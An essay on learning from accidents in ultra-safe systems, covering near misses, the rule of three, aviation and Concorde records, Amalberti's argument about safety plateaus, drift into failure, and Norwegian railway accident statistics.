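# Ultra-safe systems and the limits of learning from accidents

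## Accidents, near misses and the arithmetic of rare events

Learning from accidents is one of the oldest ways of making a dangerous technology safer. Investigators work out what caused a crash, fire or explosion, and engineers and regulators change the design or the rules to prevent a repeat. Railways and airlines became much safer partly in this way. But the method depends on having accidents to study. Safety researchers call a system ultra-safe when it has about one catastrophic accident or fewer per million flights, journeys or operations, and at that rate a single company can go a decade or more without one. People who run such systems have therefore turned to studying near misses, minor faults and the design itself. Relying on accidents is also a problem when the worst one would do so much harm that nobody could accept even one as a lesson. Nuclear weapons are the established case,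 and some researchers argue that the most capable AI systems are another.

### The basic terms

Suppose 10,000 cars cross a junction with traffic lights every day. An *accident* is an event that causes serious harm or loss, such as a collision between two cars that puts a driver in hospital. An *incident* is any reported departure from safe or normal operation, whether or not it causes harm. The collision is an incident, and so is a car running a red light on an empty road, if somebody reports it. A *near miss* is an incident that could have become an accident but did not, such as a car running the light and forcing another driver to brake hard to avoid it.

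A *precursor* is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident. A branch that has grown across the signal is a precursor even before it causes a driver to miss the light. *Exposure* is the unit of activity over which people count risk. At the junction it is one car crossing once, for an airline it is a flight, and for a nuclear reactor it is usually a year of operation. A *safeguard* is a device, rule or person that stops an error from becoming an accident. The junction's safeguards include the few seconds when every direction shows red and the second driver, who can brake.

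The meaning of "near miss" varies between fields. In hospitals, according to *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, it is an incident that does not reach the patient. A wrong dose that a nurse catches at the bedside would count, but one that the patient swallows without ill effect would count only under the wider definition above.

Near misses and precursors attract safety researchers because they happen more often than accidents and normally do little damage. For these reasons, *Flirting with Disaster*, a 2005 article by James Phimister, Vicki Bier and Howard Kunreuther in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes precursors as inexpensive opportunities to find out what could go wrong.

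### How a field learns from its accidents

Suppose the junction has twelve crashes a year. The town's engineers read the police reports, talk to the drivers and find that in most of the crashes, someone coming from the east saw the signal late because of the branch. They cut the branch, put up a second signal on the far side and count the crashes over the next year. If there are four, they have good reason to think they found the cause, but if there are eleven, they investigate again.

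The count matters because the earlier steps can go wrong without anyone noticing. The engineers may have picked the wrong cause, or drivers who now see the signal sooner may approach it faster. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) reported that he and his colleagues had often seen people adapt to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it.

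Many investigations do not lead to a fix. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 as international rules require, with regional figures ranging from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States. Recommendations don't always prevent a repeat either. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, suspected that every disaster inquiry had recommended changes to prevent another, yet similar disasters recur. More money and diligence could fix most of these problems.

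Suppose instead that the junction has one crash in ten years. The engineers investigate it just as carefully and cut the same branch, and the following year passes without a crash, as most of the years before it did. They may well have found the true cause, because people can learn a great deal from studying one event closely. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations use infrequent events to interpret their history, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2022) draws on that work when it advises airlines to treat a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point. But however carefully the engineers investigate, crashes at the junction are too rare for a count to show whether their explanation is wrong.

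### The rule of three

How much does a clean record prove? Suppose each exposure carries the same small chance *p* of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* exposures without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The conventional upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for any *n* above 30, as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

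For a target of one accident in a million exposures, 3/*n* has to equal 1/1,000,000, so *n* is three million accident-free exposures. The junction reaches three million crossings in 300 days. An airline with 100,000 flights a year needs 30 years, and a hospital that performs an operation 1,000 times a year needs 3,000 years.

The method is even less practical than those figures suggest. A single accident during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million exposures. A system whose true accident rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of passing the test by completing three million exposures without an accident. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system would need a true rate of about one in 13 million.

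In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The exact formula, which is better for so few flights, gives an upper bound of about 12%, or one loss in eight or nine flights. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the record was too short to show which estimate was right.

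Some statisticians object to the rule because it gives a pessimistic limit that people tend to use as a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include everything else they know about the system, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Someone who has checked the engineer's calculations for a bridge would not believe, after 30 safe crossings, that the next has a one-in-ten chance of bringing it down. This argument seems right, but it means that most of the confidence in a very low accident rate comes from that other knowledge, which someone also has to check.

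The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an accident, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. It also assumes that the exposures are alike. If the airline replaces its fleet in year 15, its earlier flights are weaker evidence of the risk on the next one.

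### One airline and the whole world

René Amalberti (2023), in *Safety tested by humans and organisations*, puts the accident rate of commercial jets at about one per million departures in 2017, which is around the level of ultra-safe systems on his scale of safety. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year expects one accident in ten years. Suppose it then adopts a training programme that halves the risk. Its chance of an accident-free decade rises from 37% to 61%. Whether or not an accident happens in that decade, the managers learn very little about whether the programme worked, because either outcome is quite likely with or without it.

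The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year. At one accident per million flights, they would have about 40 accidents a year, and halving the rate would give about 20. Chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 40 up or down by about six, so a fall to 20 would stand out within a year, but a fall to 36 would not. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would need 400 years to have as many accidents as the world has in one. Even a very low accident rate can therefore leave enough accidents to study, depending on the number of flights and who can combine the records.

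The real figures are close to these. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, against 54 in 37.9 million the year before. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, counted 85 in about 38 million flights in 2025, down from 95. The two bodies use different criteria. IATA counts damage to an aircraft if it is structural and repair costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's reserve value, or if the aircraft is a write-off. IATA has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so its count has gradually come to include milder events.

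The most common of these accidents in IATA's 2025 data were tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Fatal accidents are far fewer, and IATA's count of them rose from seven to eight while ICAO's fell from ten to four. ICAO called its fall a significant achievement. It may be, but chance would produce a gap that wide fairly often even if the risk held steady at about seven fatal accidents a year. IATA handles this problem by pooling five years at a time, which gives one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025. Even worldwide traffic can be too little to measure the risk of particular kinds of accident. For example, IATA recorded no loss of control in flight in 2025, although it is a leading cause of deaths.

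### Concorde's record before July 2000

The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accident from its entry into service in 1976 until 25 July 2000, when one crashed just after take-off from Paris. The fleet was tiny and made only about 80,000 flights over its whole career, according to AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft*. By the rule of three, even that many flights without a fatal accident would be compatible with a rate of about one every 27,000 flights, nearly 40 times the one-in-a-million rate. The single crash brought Concorde's rate to 12.5 fatal accidents per million flights.

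Precursors, however, were common. The French investigators' *Concorde Accident Report* lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, about one for every 1,400 flights. Twelve damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and six of those pierced a tank. None caused a fire. In the worst case, at Washington in June 1979, debris from a wheel and tyre holed three tanks and fuel leaked at four kilograms a second. The manufacturer concluded that the risk from tyre bursts was higher than the original certification had assumed. Regulators then ordered a warning system for under-inflated tyres, inspections before each take-off, and stronger wheels and tyres.

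These changes had an observable effect. When later tyre bursts led to tank punctures, only secondary debris, such as pieces of the water deflector, caused the damage. The last step of learning, checking the fix, was therefore partly possible with precursors, though it could not have been done with crashes. But the manufacturer had also judged in its study that the risk of fire was limited, partly because the holes were small, and further tests led to the conclusion that the underside of the wings needed no protection. In 2000 a tyre ran over a metal strip from another aircraft, and part of a tank burst outwards under pressure from within. No earlier event had involved a ruptured tank. The precursors had correctly shown which part of the aircraft was vulnerable but had given a misleading idea of how bad the damage could get.

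Phimister and his co-authors cite Concorde among their examples and warn that a run of precursors without an accident can lead people to think a system is more robust than it is. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

### Too rare, or too costly

Rasmussen sorted hazards by how often accidents happen and how much damage each one does. Workplace injuries are frequent and small, so managers can use injury statistics to guide safety work. Air crashes, ferry accidents and hotel fires are larger and less frequent, and designers improve the systems involved in response to the latest major accident. For reactor meltdowns and runaway reactions in chemical plants, he argued, the acceptable interval between accidents is so long that designers cannot rely on experience. They have to predict how an accident could unfold and build in several independent safeguards against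 it.

If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, all three fail together once in a million. Nobody can observe the one-in-a-million event, but 300 tests of a safeguard without a failure are enough to put its failure rate below one in 100. US nuclear regulators use records of partial failures to calculate how close a given event came to damaging a reactor core. Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Rasmussen warned that when a system has several layers of defence, the loss of one has no visible effect, so the layers tend to decay together under pressure to save money.

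His scheme combines two separate reasons why people may be unable to learn from accidents, because in mature industries the most destructive accidents are also the rarest. Accidents are *too rare* when the rate times the exposure gives too few to learn from. A single airline has this problem, and it can pool its records with other airlines or wait for more flights. Accidents are *too harmful* when even the first would be unacceptable, whatever people learned from it. More exposure doesn't help then, because it only brings the first accident closer.

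Suppose that tankers of chlorine start to use the junction, which is beside a hospital. The town does not know whether the chance of a fatal release is one in a thousand trips or one in a million, and it cannot decently find out by waiting to count the releases. Accidents with a new technology can be too harmful to learn from even when their rate is unknown and possibly high, so a severe worst case is not evidence of a low rate. Running a technology when its accidents are too harmful to learn from is *trial without error*. Researchers who studied US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control were interested in groups for which "the first error was the last trial", a phrase quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*. They came to call these groups high-reliability organizations, because they run dangerous, changeable operations with few accidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that tolerance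 for single accidents is shrinking, because the possible losses grow with the cost and destructive power of what people build.

Near misses are easier to trust as a substitute for accidents when accidents are merely rare than when even one would be unacceptable. Rare accidents still happen now and then, and investigators can then check whether the near misses they had been collecting were the right ones, as they could with Concorde's tyres. In the second case, they can't check until the accident they are trying to prevent has happened.

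## Commercial aviation and Amalberti's argument about ultra-safe systems

Airlines are the standard example of an industry in which accidents have become too rare for most companies to learn from. René Amalberti has spent much of his career studying what happens to safety work when accidents become that rare. He trained as a doctor and psychiatrist, did research for the French air force, and headed safety and human factors at the Joint Aviation Authorities, a European regulatory body, until 1999. He later criticised the kind of rule-making he had been involved in there.

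Dangerous industries usually become safer by reporting incidents, investigating accidents, standardising the work and adding a rule for each cause that investigators find. Amalberti thinks an industry has to keep using these methods to stay safe. But once accidents are extremely rare, he argues, doing more of the same brings no further improvement and can itself cause accidents. He made this case in a 2001 article, *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems*. In 2005 he applied it to hospitals with three co-authors, Yves Auroy, Donald Berwick and Paul Barach, and in 2013 he published a book on how industries trade safety against other goals.

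### From Himalayan climbing to scheduled flights

Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, ranked activities by the chance of a catastrophe per exposure:

| Approximate chance of death or catastrophe | Activities |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 30 | Climbing more than three Himalayan peaks of 8,000 metres |
| 1 in 100 | Repairing complex heart defects in children |
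| 1 in 10,000 | Surgery as a whole |
| 1 in 100,000 | Large chemical companies |
| 1 in 1,000,000 or better | Anaesthesia of healthy patients (close to this level), airlines, nuclear power, European railways |

The rows count different things. The climbers' figure covers several expeditions, while the anaesthetists' covers one operation. In *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, a chapter of *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) rated nuclear power as safe as airlines by comparing one death per million people living near a plant for five years with one death per million airline passengers. The 2005 paper focused more on the ranking than on exact values, and differences of ten or a hundred times can hold even if the figures contain a good deal of error, but smaller differences between rows mean very little.

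Amalberti has also placed the safe end of the scale at different points. His 2001 article put the frontier that no system had crossed at about one in 10 million. The 2005 article described ultra-safe medicine as better than one in 100,000 and "possibly" one in a million. On the slides for a 2016 talk, *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, he drew a wall just past one in a million and labelled it "No system beyond this point". Testing his claim that risk has a floor requires first choosing one of these numbers.

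### Five obstacles

The 2005 article identified five obstacles that stop an activity from becoming ultra-safe. The most basic is having no limit on performance. A fishing skipper can stay at sea in a force 10 storm, and an emergency doctor, however tired, has to see every patient who comes in. Amalberti thinks people who work like this cannot do better than one death in 1,000. They are usually very good at their jobs, but according to the article, the most daring experts choose the riskiest strategies and have the most bad outcomes.

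The next obstacle is professional autonomy, which keeps an activity's risk from falling below about one in 10,000. Amalberti's example is a surgeon who is running four hours late and finishes every operation without a mistake. The last patient returns to the ward around midnight, when fewer nurses are on duty to notice a complication. The safe choice would have been to cancel the last operations, but to do that the surgeon would have had to treat the ward's problems as part of the job.

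The third obstacle is the attitude of the craftsman, who sells a personal skill. Patients ask for a surgeon by name, but passengers don't ask who is flying the plane, because they assume that one airline pilot is as good as another. Amalberti and his co-authors call people who are interchangeable "equivalent actors". They used the idea to explain why anaesthesia of healthy patients is, by their figures, about 100 times as safe as surgery. Anaesthetists in planned operations follow a standard practice, and patients accept whichever one is on duty.

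That comparison makes the explanation seem stronger than it is, because the figure for anaesthesia leaves out the sickest patients, while the figure for surgery includes people who would have died without an operation. Amalberti and his co-authors acknowledged elsewhere in the article that medical risk combines the risk of the disease, the risk of the decision to treat and the risk of carrying out the treatment. Interchangeable staff can reduce only the last of these, so they probably account for only part of the hundredfold gap.

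The last two obstacles affect activities that are already safe. When accidents are rare, the public and the courts are less willing to forgive them, so managers and professionals write procedures to protect themselves. Amalberti calls this overprotection. The last obstacle is that these procedures accumulate until nobody can see where the risk is or which rules are keeping it down.

These obstacles come from a comparison of industries. A feature counted as an obstacle if every activity up to some level of safety had it and every safer activity lacked it. This method guarantees that the obstacles match the safety ranking, but it can't show that removing one would make an activity safer, because airlines differ from Himalayan climbing in many other ways.

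### Two tiers of medicine

Amalberti and colleagues proposed two tiers for medicine, because they did not think all of it should try to become ultra-safe. Blood transfusion, radiotherapy and anaesthesia of healthy patients could join the ultra-safe tier, where the work is stable, staff follow procedures, outsiders supervise them and safety comes before output. Intensive care units and surgical wards would belong to a tier of high-reliability organizations. They cannot turn patients away or predict what will be wrong with them, so they rely on experts who adapt. Their target would be a risk below one in 10,000. Patients in this tier would have to accept more risk and more errors in return for aggressive treatment.

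In the 2013 book Amalberti added a third model for people whose work depends on taking risks, such as fighter pilots and deep-sea fishermen. He also estimated that people in aviation refuse the job or wait for better conditions 40% of the time, follow procedures in good conditions 55% of the time, and improvise in 2% to 5% of cases. His estimates for medicine are 5% to 10%, 40% and 55% respectively. These figures suggest that airlines get much of their safety by avoiding risky conditions, as they did when they stopped flying after a volcano in Iceland spread ash in 2010. Avoiding exceptional conditions is sensible, but it gives the industry little practice in handling them.

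### The life cycle of a technology

Amalberti regards ultra-safety as a stage that a technology reaches late in its life. In *Navigating Safety* he described a life cycle of 30 to 100 years, based on the sociologist Thomas Hughes's studies of electric power. At the start, a few inventors build a few prototypes. Accidents are very likely, but they mostly kill the inventors rather than outsiders, so the public may not hear of them.

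The technology then spreads, and for several decades it gets cheaper, better and safer. Accidents are common enough to learn from. The public tolerates them because the technology is obviously improving. Courts are lenient because the company can plead that nobody knew about the danger, and it has often fixed the fault by the time of the trial.

Near the end of the cycle, progress slows and accidents are rare, but each one causes a crisis. Rules multiply, and money goes to the hazards that were recently in the news. After a fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel killed 39 people in 1999, France spent about €50 million on a few Alpine tunnels. According to Amalberti, this was significantly more than the state spent on all road safety in the same period, when more than 8,000 people a year were dying on French roads. Eventually, a new technology replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

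His best example is the replacement of airships by aeroplanes. He writes that for about 20 years from 1935, scheduled aeroplanes were more dangerous than the last Zeppelins had been. People tolerated the crashes because aeroplanes were improving quickly. The Zeppelins still depended on hydrogen, which burns easily, and a single disaster, the loss of the *Hindenburg*, ended their use.

The cycle is a loose historical pattern. Amalberti's prediction that satellite-guided aircraft would end the era of the airline pilot around 2030 or 2040 now looks too early. The cycle also depends on the pioneers' failures staying small, which was true of early aeroplanes but not of nuclear weapons, and may not be true of the most capable AI systems.

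### Why the usual methods stop working

Amalberti starts by arguing that an industry deals first with recurring causes of accidents, because they are the easiest to find. The accidents that remain tend to come from unusual combinations of causes. He expects future accidents in which perhaps nobody made an identifiable error and nothing really broke, but several parts of the system had each become a little weaker.

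A simplified example shows why such accidents are hard to learn from. Suppose ten minor conditions, such as a tired crew, a confusing display or a wet runway, are each present on one flight in 500, independently of the others. One or two of them are harmless, but any three together cause a crash. There are 120 possible sets of three, and each occurs once in 125 million flights, so the airline industry has about one crash per million flights. If investigators understand a crash perfectly and write a rule that reliably prevents that set of three from recurring, they remove less than 1% of the risk, because the other 119 sets can still occur.

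They would do much better to eliminate one of the ten conditions altogether, because each one appears in 36 of the 120 sets, which account for 30% of the risk. But a single crash reveals only three of the conditions. Real conditions are not independent, so some combinations are much more common than others, and investigators have a better chance of finding the ones that matter.

Regulators also cannot tell whether a new rule worked. A rule that removed 1% of the risk would have no visible effect even on the worldwide accident count, so regulators cannot distinguish the rules that prevent accidents from those that only take up time. Removing an old rule looks reckless because it might be one of the useful ones, so they keep them all.

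Amalberti and colleagues reported that Europe's aviation regulators were producing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year, although the worldwide accident rate had been flat for years. They called the system "purely additive" because it never removed old rules. French hospitals had the same problem on a smaller scale, with the government revising their fire regulations five times in eight years despite little evidence about whether the changes made fires less likely.

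A rule that doesn't improve safety can still do harm. Pilots and nurses have limited time, and when rules conflict or take too long, they start choosing which to follow. According to the 2005 paper, pilots were breaking more rules as the legal pressure on them rose. Rules can also move a risk somewhere else. Restrictions on blood donors cut the transmission of HIV and hepatitis viruses by a factor of ten, but also reduced the blood supply. In France, doctors became more reluctant to give transfusions, and severe anaemia reappeared.

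Technical safeguards can cause accidents more directly. Amalberti describes a button on Boeing 737s of the late 1980s that made the aircraft hold its altitude. To meet regulators' safety requirements, the designers disabled it during the last phase before landing, because a pilot who pressed it by accident could have disrupted an automatic landing in fog. When pilots forgot this and pressed the button, nothing happened, and some reacted wrongly in their surprise. Several accidents and serious incidents followed before the manufacturer corrected the design.

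The safest systems also weaken the skills that people need when a safeguard fails. In 1994 the crew of a Tarom Airbus A310 approaching Paris misunderstood an instruction they had given the autopilot. The aircraft went into a series of violent manoeuvres, and the crew only just regained control. The next year another Tarom A310 slowly rolled to one side after taking off from Bucharest while its crew were distracted. They could not recover, and 60 people died. Both inquiries pointed out that the pilots had too little training in flying by hand.

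Amalberti writes that the authorities refused to bring that training back because they feared a return of the "heroes" who depart from procedures. They preferred better warnings and more automation. He is not certain they were wrong. Procedures and automation had made flying very safe, and pilots who learned to improvise might do so when they should not. He knows of no way to have both the full benefit of procedures and the skill to manage without them.

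### Why Amalberti does not simply recommend studying near misses

Amalberti has doubts about learning from near misses, although people often reduce his argument to the advice that safe industries should study them because they have run out of accidents. His first worry is that people do not report near misses. In a Boston hospital in 1998, three methods together found 617 serious adverse incidents, and staff had reported about 4% of them. In a 2010 comparison, a search of the medical records of 795 patients found 355 serious incidents that neither of two reporting systems had picked up.

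Amalberti makes an exception for airlines and nuclear plants. Airlines that report more incidents also tend to be safer, but he points out that their pilots have little to gain from hiding incidents, because flight recorders and air traffic controllers would reveal most of them anyway. Few other industries monitor their staff so closely, so one that copies aviation's reporting system without its surveillance will probably get worse results.

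Better reporting would also create a new problem, because somebody would have to decide which reports matter. Safety managers often hope to catch "weak signals", small oddities that later turn out to have been warnings, but countless things could be weak signals and most mean nothing. Amalberti cites estimates that monitoring them would cost five to ten times what industries already spend on safety. He thinks weak signals are most useful when whistle-blowers use them to force managers to look at a risk they had set aside.

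Amalberti estimates that a few days of discussion among well-chosen experts will identify 50% to 60% of the risks in a field. Reading incident reports for anecdotes and immediate causes adds almost nothing, because the stories mostly confirm what the experts already knew. Studying the same incidents in depth adds about 10 percentage points, and formal analysis of how the system works adds another 15 to 25. These percentages are best read as one experienced person's judgement, because nobody has a complete list of risks to check them against. If they are roughly right, near misses are worth studying but are far from the main source of knowledge.

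Amalberti also doubts that fewer errors always means more safety. In *Navigating Safety*, he writes that people at work make several errors an hour and correct most of them before anything happens. The number of errors is a poor guide to the risk of an accident, and a decline in people's ability to notice and correct them is a better warning sign. In an interview published as *Safety management in complex and dangerous systems*, he said that noticing their own mistakes also shows people how much attention a task needs. For example, drivers who drift slightly towards the edge of the lane and steer back learn something about how alert they are. On this view, a system that hid every small error from its operators would take away a signal they use to stay in control.

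Amalberti mainly recommends simplifying the safest systems. He and his colleagues advised removing regulations that achieve nothing and giving clinicians more room to decide. In 2013 he added that industries should not move towards ultra-safety faster than society demands, and should adjust or even relax safety rules that no longer fit the work.

This advice conflicts with his own argument, because accidents that are too rare to show that a rule helps are also too rare to show that removing it is harmless. A rule that prevents one crash in 10 million flights would look useless at almost any airline for decades. A regulator could still drop rules that contradict each other or address equipment nobody uses any more, but to drop others it would need evidence other than accidents. Giving experts more freedom is also hard to reconcile with his claim in the 2013 book that mixing features of different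 safety models generally brings no improvement and may do harm. In his 2016 slides, he still listed "the next challenge" as keeping people able to handle surprises while adding more rules.

### Drift into failure

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University, took up Amalberti's idea that the remaining accidents in ultra-safe systems come from ordinary work. He argues that organizations drift into failure through a long series of small decisions, each reasonable-looking at the time.

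Suppose an airline greases a part of the tail every 500 flight hours. After a few years without problems, its engineers extend the interval by 20%. Nothing goes wrong, so they keep extending it by the same percentage, and after eight extensions it is about 2,150 hours. Each time, they compare the new interval only with the previous one, which had a clean record, and never with the original. If the part eventually wears out and the aircraft crashes, an investigator may not find a broken rule, because the airline changed the rule each time. Everyone was doing normal work, and there may have been no incident to report before the crash.

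Amalberti describes a similar process, which he calls migration and bases partly on Rasmussen's work. Staff who have to do more with fewer people start to take shortcuts, which save time and please managers, and for a long while nothing goes wrong. He estimates that under strong economic pressure, 40% to 50% of procedures can end up in a zone that is formally forbidden but normal in practice. If managers respond by tightening the rules, they widen the gap between the rules and the work, which produces more violations. He would rather redesign the rules around the work people really do, and let colleagues restrain the few who go much further than the rest.

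Drift describes past accidents convincingly but is less useful as a warning. Companies extend maintenance intervals and drop unnecessary steps all the time, often with good reason, and most of them do not have a crash. A manager who is told that the company may be drifting still has to work out which of hundreds of small changes are dangerous. In the example, a maintenance engineer could do this without waiting for an accident by measuring wear on the part, but would first have to know that the part matters.

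### Learning from flights on which nothing went wrong

If accidents grow out of ordinary work, it makes sense to study ordinary work directly. Airlines already do this in two ways that Amalberti describes, neither of which depends on anyone deciding to report an incident. In one, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on a routine flight and notes their errors. In the other, an airline analyses the recorder data from every flight, flags any value outside a normal range, and has a person look into the cause.

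Minor conditions provide much more data than crashes. In the example of the ten conditions, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would see each one about 200 times in that year. If it took steps that halved one of them, the count would fall to about 100, a far larger drop than chance would normally explain. The airline could therefore tell within a year whether the steps had worked, which it could never do by counting crashes.

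The airline in the example would not know whether the condition mattered. It can reduce the right conditions only if somebody has told it which ten to count, and the data from safe flights doesn't show which ten those are. The normal range for each value also comes from engineers' existing ideas about what is dangerous. Amalberti expected automatic monitoring to make it easy to find deviations but hard to decide what to do about them. The researchers Elvik and Voll used Norwegian railways to test a separate question, whether incident counts rise and fall with accident counts.

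After an unusually good year for commercial jets in 2012, the Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit group, warned that precursors to accidents were still present and that some near misses were only one or two variables away from being accidents. This was a practical reason to look beyond accidents. The foundation has since promoted "learning from all operations", which means studying how crews usually cope with bad weather, late changes and faulty equipment, as well as the occasions when they fail. This approach fits Amalberti's view that the ability to correct errors matters more than their number. It could also reveal that a flight that looked routine on paper was safe only because an experienced captain noticed something that the next captain might miss.

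But successful flights can mislead too. A crew that takes a shortcut and lands safely gains more evidence that the shortcut works, which is how drift happens. Learning the right lesson requires judging how much margin was left, and that takes a theory of how an accident could occur.

### Leveson's objection

Dekker and others sometimes present these ideas as a break with the past. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, calls the traditional approach Safety-I. It aims to have as few things as possible go wrong, mainly by reacting to failures. His alternative, Safety-II, aims to have as many things as possible go right by understanding everyday work.

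Nancy Leveson thinks this misdescribes the tradition. In *Safety III* (2020), she wrote that after 40 years in safety engineering she did not recognise Safety-I, except perhaps in a very few organizations with the least sophisticated methods. She added that Hollnagel had confused two almost entirely different fields. Workplace safety deals with injuries to staff, while system safety deals with the design of things like aircraft and reactors. System safety engineers have long used hazard analysis to work out from a design how it could cause harm before it does.

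Amalberti's own book supports her on this point, because its list of standard tools includes several for finding dangers in advance. In one, engineers divide a planned chemical plant into sections and ask what would happen if each flow or pressure differed from its intended value. In another, they go through the steps of a process and rate how often each could fail and how bad the result would be. Airlines became ultra-safe partly by anticipating crashes that had not yet happened.

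This limits how much Amalberti's argument can prove. The argument explains why learning from experience runs out, but designers can also learn from advance analysis, which doesn't run out in the same way. He would reply that advance analysis has limits too. By his estimate, even an industry that used every method perfectly would find only 90% to 95% of its risks, and the analysis would then lose about 2% of its value a year in nuclear power and 20% in medicine or software. If those losses compound, a nuclear plant's analysis would keep about 90% of its value after five years, and a software company's about a third. The numbers are again rough, but advance analysis does seem to work best for technologies that change slowly.

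The remaining accidents may also be less unusual than Amalberti suggests. *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* (2011) starts from the observation that major accidents keep happening that seem preventable and have similar systemic causes. The two views may be compatible, because an accident can involve a sequence of technical events that nobody has seen before and still have a familiar background, such as managers who ignored warnings or a regulator with too few staff. A safe industry could then still learn from old accidents, including those in other industries, if it looked at the background as well as the sequence.

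### Has the floor held?

Amalberti and his co-authors wrote in 2005 that the safety of airlines worldwide had been stuck at about one in a million for years. Whether that is still true depends on which accidents are counted. IATA's total for 2025 gives a rate of 1.3 accidents per million flights, slightly worse than the roughly one per million Amalberti gave for 2017. By that measure the plateau has lasted, but his scale is meant to measure catastrophes, and most of the 2025 accidents killed nobody.

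Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer. Dell's *Safe place vs safe person* gives a rate of one per million departures for scheduled US airlines between 1980 and 1990. In 2021–2025 IATA's worldwide rate, which includes countries with much weaker records than the United States, was one per 5.6 million. Assuming about 35 million flights a year, airlines had roughly 31 fatal accidents in those five years, compared with 50 in 2012–2016. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 20, so the recent fall is probably real, and the longer fall since the 1980s is too large to be due to chance.

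The accident rate has therefore fallen below the supposed floor of one in a million. Mining Weekly's *Radically new approach is needed to advance aviation safety* reported that Dekker argued at a 2014 symposium near Johannesburg that traditional approaches would not reduce the airline accident rate any further. The rate has apparently fallen since, which counts against his prediction. But the accident figures cannot separate the effects of traditional rules and investigations, monitoring of normal flights, and newer aircraft, so he may still have been right about the methods.

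Amalberti has a better defence, because he never claimed that every airline had reached the limit. In his 2013 book, he wrote that an industry could become about ten times safer without changing its basic approach. He cited accident rates ranging from 0.63 per million departures in Western countries to 7.41 in Africa. The world average can fall a long way as less safe airlines catch up, even if the safest ones have stopped improving.

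The frontier in Amalberti's 2001 article, one in 10 million, is harder to beat. At 40 million flights a year, it would mean four fatal accidents a year worldwide. ICAO counted four in 2025, but IATA counted eight, and a single year's count depends too much on chance to show whether aviation has reached the frontier. Five years in a row at that level would be much harder to explain by chance.

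## Norwegian railways: what incident counts can and cannot show

Amalberti based his argument mostly on comparisons between industries. In *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (2014), Rune Elvik and Nils Gaute Voll of the Institute of Transport Economics in Oslo checked some of his points against 50 years of records from Norway's main-line railways. They wanted to know whether the people who run a very safe railway can still tell if it is getting safer.

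### Estimating risk from 23 accidents

Between 1962 and 2011 Norway had 23 fatal train accidents, a category that covers collisions, derailments and trains hitting obstacles such as landslides. Published statistics did not list them separately, so Elvik and Voll compiled the count from official figures, annual reports and newspaper archives. The accidents killed 81 people, 46 of them in two collisions, one in 1975 and one in 2000.

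With so few accidents, the choice of period can determine whether trains look safer than buses. From 2002 to 2011, 0.07 train passengers died per billion kilometres of travel, against 0.29 bus passengers. Starting the train figures in 1992 raises the train rate to 0.46, above the bus rate. Almost all of that increase comes from the collision in 2000.

Elvik and Voll avoided this choice by fitting a trend to all 50 years, as the researcher A. W. Evans had done for British trains:

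λ(*t*) = α × *k*ₜ × exp(β*t*)

Here λ(*t*) is the expected number of accidents in five-year period *t*, *k*ₜ is the distance trains ran in millions of kilometres, α sets the starting level and β is the rate of change. For fatal train accidents, the estimates were 0.038 for α and −0.222 for β, so the risk fell by about 4.4% a year. By 2011 it was 3.7 fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres. Trains ran 46.3 million kilometres that year, so the expected number of fatal accidents was 0.17, or about one every six years. The chance of a fatal accident on a 100-kilometre journey was about one in 2.7 million, which is ultra-safe by most definitions.

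The expected number of deaths is less certain, because it depends on how many people a fatal accident kills. Using the median of the five-year averages, 1.92 deaths per accident, Elvik and Voll expected 0.33 deaths in 2011. The overall average of 3.52 gives 0.60. Deaths per accident seemed to be rising, though the rise could easily be due to chance. Extending that trend gives 5.89 deaths per accident and 1.01 expected deaths. All three estimates are far below the 168 deaths on Norwegian roads in 2011.

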